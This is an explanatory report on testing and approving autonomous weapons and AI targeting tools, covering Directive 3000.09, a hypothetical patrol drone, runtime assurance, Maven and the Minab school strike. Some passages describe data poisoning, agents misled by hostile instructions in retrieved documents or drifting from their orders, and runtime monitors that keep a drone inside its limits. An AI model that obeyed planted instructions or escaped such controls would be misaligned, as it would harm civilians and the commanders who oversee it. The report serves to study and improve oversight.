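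Intercepting ballistic missiles on a test range provided weak evidence about the main risk in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was shooting down friendly aircraft, because these vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties during the invasion. If each sortie had given Patriot batteries 25 chances to misidentify the aircraft, they would have had about a million chances. Two fatal errors in a million would be an excellent record for most machines, and testers would need about 1.5 million failure-free trials to demonstrate an error rate that low.

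The Tornado's loss also depended on a combination of four conditions: silent identification equipment, a descent towards the battery, missing communications and a new crew. A pairwise test plan could have covered every pair of these without ever combining all four. Once the inquiry had found the broad criteria, however, engineers could read and tighten them. A learned classifier has no such list, so its developers would have to retrain and retest it.

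### The Mojave trials of July 2026

From 20 to 29 July 2026 the US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6, an experiment at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave desert. About 10,000 people tried out more than 90 technologies and concepts, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. They fought mock battles against a resident enemy force that was free to choose its tactics.

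Heat caused much of the trouble. In temperatures approaching 43 degrees Celsius, servers overheated and batteries ran down and would not recharge, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Minval. (Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) cites a British report of a 50.5-degree peak.) Starlink satellite terminals also overheated and carried less data, so soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026).

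In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said that his Bolt-M, an armed drone made by Anduril, overheated if he kept it in the air too long. He had flown it less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, partly because the airspace was crowded. High winds and desert ridges limited other drones. A water-cooled Perimeter 8 drone worked day and night, which suggests that better cooling can solve at least part of the problem.

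These troubles reveal little about whether a machine can recognise a target. Some drones could track a target automatically or fly home after losing their connection, but soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified the targets themselves from the video. The reported problems divide as follows:

| What happened | Probable kind of failure | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals, servers and drones overheated | Hardware | Run the equipment in a heated chamber |
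| Wind and ridges disrupted flights | Flight control and radio range | Repeat the route in measured wind, with signal strength recorded |
| Enemy jamming disturbed the video until drones flew higher | Radio link | Repeat the flight with the jammer on and off |
| One soldier reported slow assembly and delayed video, which the maker questioned | Equipment, training or operator error | Compare the soldier's account with the drone's logs |
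| A machine chose the wrong target by itself | Learned behaviour | No such case in these accounts, because soldiers chose the targets |

The two kinds of failure can overlap. A hot camera produces a noisier picture, and dust on the lens hides detail, so a hardware fault can lead a classifier to a wrong answer. Testers can look for the cause by recording exactly what the classifier received and replaying it in a cool laboratory. If the error disappears, the computer or its connections probably failed in the field. If the error returns, the classifier cannot handle that input, and a clean picture of the same scene will show whether the camera caused the problem. A better fan might fix the first fault, while the second may need a better sensor, new training pictures or a narrower operational envelope.

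Problems at Fort Irwin were also hard to diagnose. The army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone, as they should in an operational test. But Joe Ailinger, a spokesman for the drone maker Teledyne, told DefenseScoop that his company had very little time to train the operators, and manufacturers could not immediately tell operator error from malfunction. The army's evaluators concentrated on its new command network and compared soldiers' complaints with digital logs.

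Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that Army leaders said the network had proved effective and that larger units would get it next. The evaluators, still working on their results, were pleased that manufacturers were fixing software and adding functions between exercises. Because of these changes, the next exercise will test a somewhat different system from the one that overheated in July.

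## How are autonomous weapons tested and approved before fielding?

The soldiers at Fort Irwin chose their drones' targets themselves. To field a drone that selects its own targets, the US Army would usually need three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve the weapon twice, in addition to the ordinary tests. This requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023.

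### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also complete each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.

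The directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically. It makes the Under Secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Until someone sets a threshold for a particular weapon, one official could accept a few hundred successful trials while another could require the 30,000 needed to show fewer than one wrongful engagement in 10,000.

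This testing standard also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. The senior review applies to fewer weapons. The Under Secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for research and engineering must also approve formal development, and the Under Secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding.

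The test office (DOT&E) judges whether the programmes it oversees have met the testing standard, but its head has no vote. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the office has a representative on the working group for autonomous weapons.

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets
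- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with a supervising operator and only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

The argument for exempting defensive weapons is that nobody has time to approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive at once, and that armed forces have used such weapons for decades. But the "equipment" these weapons target may have people inside it, as did the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. A similar battery would probably be exempt today, whether its crew approved each shot or only supervised.

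The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop, as long as the robot defended itself against equipment, not people.

### Has the Pentagon changed or waived the rules in 2026?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the Pentagon must then review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego's office said one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Defense Secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if the update shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

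The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal 2026 has a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The department tells the public much less. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department still disclosed little. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons have passed the review, or whether anyone has waived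 it this year.

The organisations that test these weapons may change too. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started Project Agincourt, a plan to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names one task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the people who deploy a weapon also run its operational test, they have a reason to want it to pass. It is not yet clear whether the task force would work alongside the services' independent test agencies or take over some of their work.

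### The manual and the guidebooks

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, issued on 9 December 2024, sets out detailed procedures for operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual is binding, though DOT&E, the department's operational test office, can approve exceptions for programmes it oversees. DOT&E announced an overhaul of its manuals in March 2026 but does not appear to have replaced this one yet.

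The two 2025 developmental testing guidebooks, one on AI-enabled systems and the other on autonomous systems, also appear to be current, but they are advisory. The Department of Defense states that the autonomous systems guidebook "is not a directive". That guidebook doesn't cover software that only helps people decide and takes no physical action itself.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on examples with known answers. Its larger gap is that it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The Pentagon intends to add both to the manual when test methods mature.

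### An invented patrol drone

Suppose a company builds an armed drone that patrols a strip of desert border, looks for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without input from an operator. None of the exemptions applies, so the drone needs both senior approvals.

The programme first defines the drone's envelope, meaning where and when it may operate. The drone must stay inside a strip 60 kilometres long and 20 wide, fly only in daylight and in winds of up to 15 metres a second, and never come within two kilometres of a village. It may attack two types of launcher. Testers then know which conditions to cover, and commanders know which uses have no evidence behind them, but this step cannot rule out any fault in the drone. The autonomous systems guidebook warns that requirements are often too broad, incomplete or untestable. For example, "avoid civilian vehicles" becomes testable only when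 reworded as something trials could disprove, such as "attack fewer than one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it passes in daylight".

The manual divides the pictures and other data for perception software into four sets. Developers train the software on the first set and tune it on the second, called the validation set (a term unrelated to validating a simulation). They share the third with the testers so that both can compare results. The testers keep the fourth, an independent test set, to themselves, and it must include unfamiliar examples.

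The independent set must not share any items with the other sets, but near-identical frames from one film would meet that requirement. Testers will learn more if they collect the independent set in different places, on different days and with different vehicles.

Suppose the drone's independent set has 500 scenes with a launcher and 3,000 with only other vehicles. The software finds 450 of the launchers and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98.6 per cent. But software that never detected anything would score 86 per cent, so the manual also calls for recall and precision. Recall is the share of real launchers that the software finds, here 90 per cent. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, here 100 per cent. If the scenes are independent, the absence of false alarms rules out a false alarm rate above 0.1 per cent, at 95 per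 cent confidence, for scenes like those in the set.

The set becomes less useful each time testers report a score. Suppose developers submit 20 versions that each miss 10 per cent of launchers on average. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will appear to miss only about 7.5 per cent by luck. Keeping that version improves the score without improving the drone. Testers can avoid this by saving some scenes for the final version, and under the manual, the set is also expected to grow over time.

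**Simulating missions.** Testers now combine the perception software with the software that plans and flies the mission. They can simulate thousands of missions and use a program to search for small changes that alter the outcome. Suppose the search shows that the drone checks its distance from villages only before it dives, so it keeps attacking a launcher that drives towards one. Programmers add a check during the dive, and testers run the same missions again. This can rule out that fault in the simulated cases, including some too dangerous to stage, but not errors caused by real dust that the simulator renders poorly. That limitation is one reason officials must accredit the simulator for this use.

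**Flying with a safety operator.** Next, the drone carries a dummy weapon over a test range while someone on the ground stands ready to take control. These flights can rule out gross problems with vibration, heat or delays between the camera and the controls. Testers should also record what the software perceived and which actions it considered, a practice the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation. For example, the recording might show that a drone turned away from a bus only because it briefly lost the picture, after mistaking the bus for a launcher.

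When the safety operator intervenes, the flight is harder to score because nobody sees what the drone would have done next. Suppose the operator intervenes in 5 of 100 flights, and the manufacturer argues that the drone would have corrected itself in three of them. The true failure rate could be as high as 10 per cent if testers count all five interventions as failures, but only 6 per cent if they count two. Testers should decide how to count interventions before the flights, when nobody knows which rule would favour the result they want.

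**Testing with ordinary users and deception.** Soldiers from an ordinary unit then plan and run missions. The manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its envelope. Testers can ask the soldiers to write down a prediction before each run. If the soldiers are right in 46 of 50 runs inside the envelope but only 12 of 20 outside it, they may not notice trouble in time to stop an attack.

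An opposing team meanwhile tries to fool the drone with nets, decoys and jammers. The manual also calls for tests of data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data the software learns from, and of attempts to query the software for useful information. If the team shows the drone one type of decoy ten times and the drone never attacks it, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that this decoy works no more than about a quarter of the time. They learn little about decoys the team did not think of, and a real enemy would have longer to experiment.

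**Retesting after an update.** A year later, the developers retrain the software to recognise launchers under camouflage nets. Testers replay the stored scenes, rerun the missions that exposed old faults and repeat some of the flights. This can rule out the return of those faults in the repeated cases, but retraining may have caused new errors in other cases.

Officials must also decide whether the drone needs another senior review. The directive requires one if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the new version falls outside what the officials approved. Flying at night would clearly require a new review, but seeing through nets might not, despite the risk of new errors. The manual requires the programme to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. It also says testers should support ways of returning a fielded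 system to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

### Runtime assurance

Testing cannot show that the drone's main controller will never take it across the border. To prevent a crossing, the designers use runtime assurance, pairing a small, proven monitor with an equally simple backup controller.

Several times a second, the main controller proposes a movement, and the monitor calculates whether the drone could still turn back before the border after making it. If so, the movement goes ahead. If not, the backup controller takes over, turns the drone away and keeps it circling until it is safe to hand back control.

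The calculation depends on how much room the drone needs to turn. In a level turn, the radius is

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where v is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At 40 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, r is about 163 metres. If the drone is heading straight for the border, reacts in half a second and may be 15 metres from its reported position, the backup must take over about 200 metres before the border (163 + 20 + 15).

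That figure assumes still air. A tailwind of 10 metres a second would push the drone towards the border throughout the turn and raise the distance to about 270 metres. A monitor that ignored the wind could work as specified and still let the drone cross by 70 metres. Engineers therefore have to test the assumptions about wind, reaction time and position, even if they have proved the monitor's program correct. If those assumptions hold, the proof rules out a crossing whatever the main controller does.

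US Air Force F-16s have carried a system based on a similar idea since 2014. When the computer predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is unconscious or disoriented, the system rolls the aircraft upright and puts it into a climb. The system has saved more than ten pilots.

Both examples use quantities that instruments can measure, and both have a safe action available. Deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher or a bus is harder because it has no simple measurement to check. A second classifier could do the checking, but it would need the same kind of testing as the first and might make the same mistakes. There may also be no safe action in the last second of a dive. Designers can prohibit the drone from attacking unless every check has passed by a set point, but something can still change after that.

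### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. Its AI pilots came from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

In August 2020, before any of this software flew in a real fighter, DARPA held a contest in a simulator. The winning program, built by Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The simulator gave the program perfect information about its opponent's position. The program also won largely through head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid human pilots to practise.

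AI pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the results in simulation. In September 2023, the AI pilots flew close-range mock fights against a real F-16 with a human pilot, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA did not announce who won. Human pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off at any time, and DARPA said they never had to during these fights.

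The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This speed was the programme's main achievement, because engineers could correct an error and soon fly again. But since the software kept changing, the flights were not 21 trials of the same program. If the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would support a lower bound of 87 per cent on its reliability. The final version may have flown only once or twice, so engineers would have to argue from the nature of each change that the earlier flights are still evidence of its reliability.

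The flights showed that learned software could control a real fighter close to another aircraft while following safety rules. They did not test whether it could pick out an enemy among friendly and civilian aircraft, because everyone knew which aircraft was the opponent. Nobody fired a real weapon, and safety pilots were on every flight. The AI pilots were trained largely through reinforcement learning, so Manual 5000.101 would not cover an operational test of a weapon based on them.

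### Britain's rules and the legal review

The Pentagon's directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target, and it exempts those that attack only targets people have selected from senior review. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook on "dependable AI" whose first part came out in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence and requires more scrutiny where the risk is greater. It therefore applies to software that recommends targets to a person as well as to autonomous weapons.

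The UK Ministry of Defence makes senior officers across its organisation responsible for applying the policy. They described their progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). On publishing it, the ministry called the work "the start of a journey" (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025), so the rules should not be taken as proof that every project already follows them.

Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review. The Pentagon's General Counsel helps coordinate this review for weapons that go to the senior officials.

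The lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a particular military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, they can answer mostly from the design and from tests of the ammunition, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. For the patrol drone, the answer depends on how its software behaves, so the lawyers would need to know how often it misidentifies each kind of civilian vehicle as a launcher, in which conditions, and what it does when a classification is uncertain.

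The 3,000 scenes without a false alarm would help the lawyers judge the drone, but only in daylight and around the kinds of vehicles those scenes contained. On that evidence, they could approve the drone for the desert strip and reject it for a town. If testers could not predict how the drone would behave even in the desert, the lawyers would have no sound basis for a decision. Partly for this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross has since 2021 urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

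Article 36 does not specify how states must carry out the legal review or require them to publish it. Australia has described its approach more openly than most. Its 2019 paper for a UN meeting set out nine stages of control over a weapon, from the legal framework and design to the limits that commanders set and an evaluation after use. Testing and legal review together make up one of the nine stages, so a weapon that passes them still faces further checks. The paper does not include results for any weapon.

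A recent Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The period begins when the lawyers have the necessary information, so whether the deadline shortens testing depends on what information counts as necessary. The services must also not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves unnecessary work on unchanged hardware, but the services may need new tests to tell whether retraining a classifier is a material change.

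### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how projects apply the Pentagon's general principles for AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or help with decisions.

The survey asked about six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memorandum. They cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to apply them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The last column below gives the range of true proportions, at 95 per cent confidence, that would be compatible with each answer if GAO had chosen the ten at random:

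| Answer | Projects out of ten | Compatible range across all projects |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26–88% |
| Requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| The respondent did not know whether monitoring would continue after fielding | 3 | 7–65% |

These ranges are too wide to be of much use, and they still understate the uncertainty. GAO selected the projects, and ten is less than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February. The people running the projects also supplied the answers, and some projects were at an early stage, when a respondent might reasonably not know about monitoring.

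A team that has identified risks may be better prepared than one that has not looked for any. The answer about requirements is more worrying but less clear. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases, which sounds worse than KJZZ's wording. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets came from a memo and were not a department instruction.

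The three uncertain answers about monitoring matter most for testing. Under Manual 5000.101, the test strategy for an AI-enabled system must include a plan for monitoring changes in its design or surroundings. The survey does not show that any of the three projects broke this rule, because it is unclear from public accounts which of them, if any, yet needed such a plan. But a programme that does not monitor a fielded weapon may not notice when conditions no longer resemble those in its tests.

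GAO's findings about staff do not depend on the small sample. The responsible AI division had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan by April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the council where officials discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the ten organisations said they had difficulties during that time that the council could have helped solve. The Pentagon agreed to address the staff shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

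## How can AI that recommends targets be tested?

The senior reviews for autonomous weapons don't apply to software that only recommends targets, because a person approves each strike. But staff may act on thousands of recommendations in one war, and a wrong one can kill civilians, just as an armed drone's mistake can. Testers have to judge the software, the information it uses and the people who approve its recommendations.

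### What the Maven Smart System does

The main American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. The main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

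Maven's image classifiers draw a box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or correct the label. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack in the same program and watches the result. Maven can therefore affect every stage of the kill chain, from finding a target to assessing the damage.

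Maven also contains large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Cameron Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, so his claim is first-hand, but he also heads the office that runs Maven. A White House count of 8 April gives the same figure for the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American forces hit more than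 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and an average of about 320 a day for the rest of that period. CENTCOM announced further strikes on 13 July.

War on the Rocks reports the 13,000 targets as 13,000 "strikes", but one target may need several weapons, so the two counts can differ widely. The official figure also doesn't show how many targets the software proposed. "Enabled" could describe a launcher that a classifier found that morning or a headquarters that analysts had listed years earlier and staff merely processed in Maven. Judging the software's recommendations requires separate counts for these two groups.

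Officials have published much more about speed. Stanley said that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", and that synchronising targeting across CENTCOM's region now took hours rather than weeks. An assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Testers can check such claims by timing the work and counting the staff, but to check whether recommendations are correct, they have to know what was really at each location.

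Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology worked, but his statement gives no error rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The latest public accuracy figures date from 2024, when Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects in Army evaluations and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30 per cent, Air Force Times reports. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since those evaluations, which is plausible, but no published scores confirm it.

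### What to measure

A single accuracy score mixes errors with very different consequences. Testers need at least five measures:

| Measure | The error | How to measure it | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| False nominations | The software proposes something that is not a valid target | Share of nominations that are wrong, in scenes whose contents testers know | The scenes contained far more targets than a real landscape |
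| Missed targets | The software overlooks a valid target | Share of known targets that it does not propose | The targets stood in the open |
| Location error | The coordinates are wrong | Distance from a surveyed position | A small average with a few very large errors |
| Out-of-date information | The record used to be right | Age of the evidence, and share of outdated records that somebody catches | Someone changed the date on a file without looking at new images |
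| Joint decision | People and software together approve a wrong target or reject a right one | Trials in which staff decide with and without the software | Staff had more time than they would in war |

A classifier can correctly recognise an object that isn't a valid target. Whether anyone may attack a lorry, for example, depends on who is using it and for what. Pictures alone often can't show this, so testers need scenes in which they know how each object is being used.

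### Why most nominations can be wrong

Suppose Maven or a similar system examines 10,000 objects, of which 1 per cent are valid targets, and that its classifier finds 95 per cent of the valid targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. The system would nominate 95 of the 100 valid targets, along with 198 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 32 per cent of its nominations would be correct, even though it had classified about 98 per cent of all the objects correctly.

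The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of objects that are valid targets in the first place. The same classifier gives these results:

| Valid targets among 10,000 objects | True nominations | False nominations | Share of nominations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |

Developers often test with roughly equal numbers of targets and other objects, because real targets are rare and they want enough examples of each. Such a test can measure how often the classifier finds a target and how often it flags something else. But if developers quote a 98 per cent score from such a test as the share of nominations that users can trust, they will mislead anyone who works where targets are scarce. That share can also fall during a campaign, even if the classifier has not changed, because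 forces destroy targets while the number of buses and sheds stays the same.

If 100 of the 10,000 objects are targets, developers would have to cut the false nominations from 198 to 5 for 95 per cent of nominations to be right. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.05 per cent. To demonstrate that rate at 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 6,000 independent scenes with no false alarms.

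People review the list before anyone fires. If they reject 90 per cent of the false nominations and mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the true ones, 20 false and 90 true nominations remain. This is a large improvement, but 18 per cent of the approved targets are still wrong.

Reviewers also need time. War on the Rocks cites a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

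### When the reviewer sees the same error

The 90 per cent rejection rate assumes that reviewers can spot any kind of false nomination. Suppose half of the 198 false nominations come from outdated or mistaken records, and the reviewers' screens show the same records. The reviewers have no reason to doubt those 99, so they approve them all. They also approve 10 per cent of the other 99, which brings the total to 109 wrong approvals instead of 20.

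A second reviewer at an identical screen would hardly help. If each reviewer independently caught 90 per cent of the false nominations, the second would cut wrong approvals from 20 to 2. With the shared records, wrong approvals fall only from 109 to 100. This is a common-cause failure, as with the torpedo depth recorder at Newport. A reviewer becomes a more independent check by looking at fresh images from another source, preferably before seeing the software's recommendation.

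Public accounts of a mistaken strike in Iran describe a failure of this sort, though they don't make clear what part the software played. On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers had taken the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

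The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. What is known about the software comes from unnamed sources:

- Some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.
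- The Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and officials ignored them to save time, according to a CNN report summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

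The first two accounts seem to conflict, since staff who ignored an alert must have received one, but both could be true of different people or different parts of the system. None of the accounts establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target, so the strike is poor evidence about the accuracy of Maven's classifiers. It is better evidence that testers should examine old records as carefully as new images, because a perfect classifier and exact coordinates would not have helped if the file still described the building as part of a base.

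Testers can measure this danger by planting faults. They could mix 50 records they know are out of date with 1,000 current ones, give staff the deadlines of a real campaign and count how many of the 50 remain on the final list. If staff caught 45, the true share they miss could still be as high as 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Repeating the trial with the software's alerts switched off would show how much the alerts help. The trial would also directly test the tools that, according to the Bloomberg account, Palantir built after the attack to recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies.

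### Why the war itself supplies few answers

Even after thousands of strikes, testers may not know how often the AI recommended the right target. A picture of a destroyed building shows that the weapon hit it, but it seldom shows who was inside or what they were doing. The enemy usually controls the site and may hide military losses or exaggerate civilian ones. Analysts who check the result using the file that led to the strike may also repeat any mistake in that file.

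Missed targets are even harder to count, because nobody investigates most of the objects the software passed over. In the example with 100 targets, the classifier does not flag 9,707 objects, including five targets. If analysts examined 500 of the unflagged objects at random, they would have a 77 per cent chance of finding none of the five targets.

Testers can get better ground truth from exercises in which they place the vehicles themselves and record their positions. They can also use old surveillance of places where it later became clear what had happened, as long as the developers did not train the software on it. Both methods cover fewer kinds of scene than a war does, and testers learn little from an exercise about how an enemy uses civilian buildings.

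### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine even when better evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no computer. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation 65 per cent of the time, although they could see other instruments that contradicted it and that they knew were reliable.

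A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to targeting. More than 500 participants in two experiments saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures without its mark and had to say which it was and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then reconsider. They reversed most of the decisions that the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

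How much people rely on an AI's advice also seems to depend on how much they know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

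None of these participants was a trained targeting officer, so the percentages don't carry over to a headquarters. Training should make officers more sceptical, while fatigue and deadlines may make them less so. The experiments do show that adding a person doesn't always correct the machine's errors.

Advice from software can make a good analyst less accurate. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task the analyst is right 84 per cent of the time and the software 60 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 43 per cent of cases. If the analyst accepts the software's answer in half of those cases, regardless of which is right, the final answer will be right only 72 per cent of the time. If the analyst somehow accepted it only when the software was right, the figure would rise to 94 per cent. Testing the analyst and the software separately doesn't show which result to expect.

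Testers therefore have to directly measure the decisions officers make with the software. They can give the same cases to officers working alone, to the software alone, and to other officers working with the software. Some cases should be ones the software gets wrong, and officers should record a first judgment before they see its recommendation. Approval rates are not enough, because an officer who approves 99 recommendations out of 100 may have excellent software or may have stopped checking it.

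### Agents and the assumptions behind tests

An AI agent takes over more of the staff's work. It combines a language model with software that lets the model pursue a goal over many steps, choose which databases to search, use other programs and store notes. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues asked whether existing test methods suit such systems. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

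The August 2026 study is a literature review. Its researchers tested no fielded system, and they inferred most of the problems from descriptions of agents and of test methods. Secret programmes may already have solved some of them. The study is useful because it identifies eight assumptions that testers make, in four groups, and explains how agents weaken each:

| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
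|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent puts together new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to retrieve, and a retrieved document may contain hostile instructions |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | Tools, databases and other agents can join after the test |
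| Stability | Repeated trials behave alike | A small difference early on changes every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored notes alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities, through new intelligence or through misreading its orders |
| Composability | Parts that work separately will work together | Agents send one another free text, and errors spread with it |
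| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Behaviour shifts, and the work moves faster than staff can check it |

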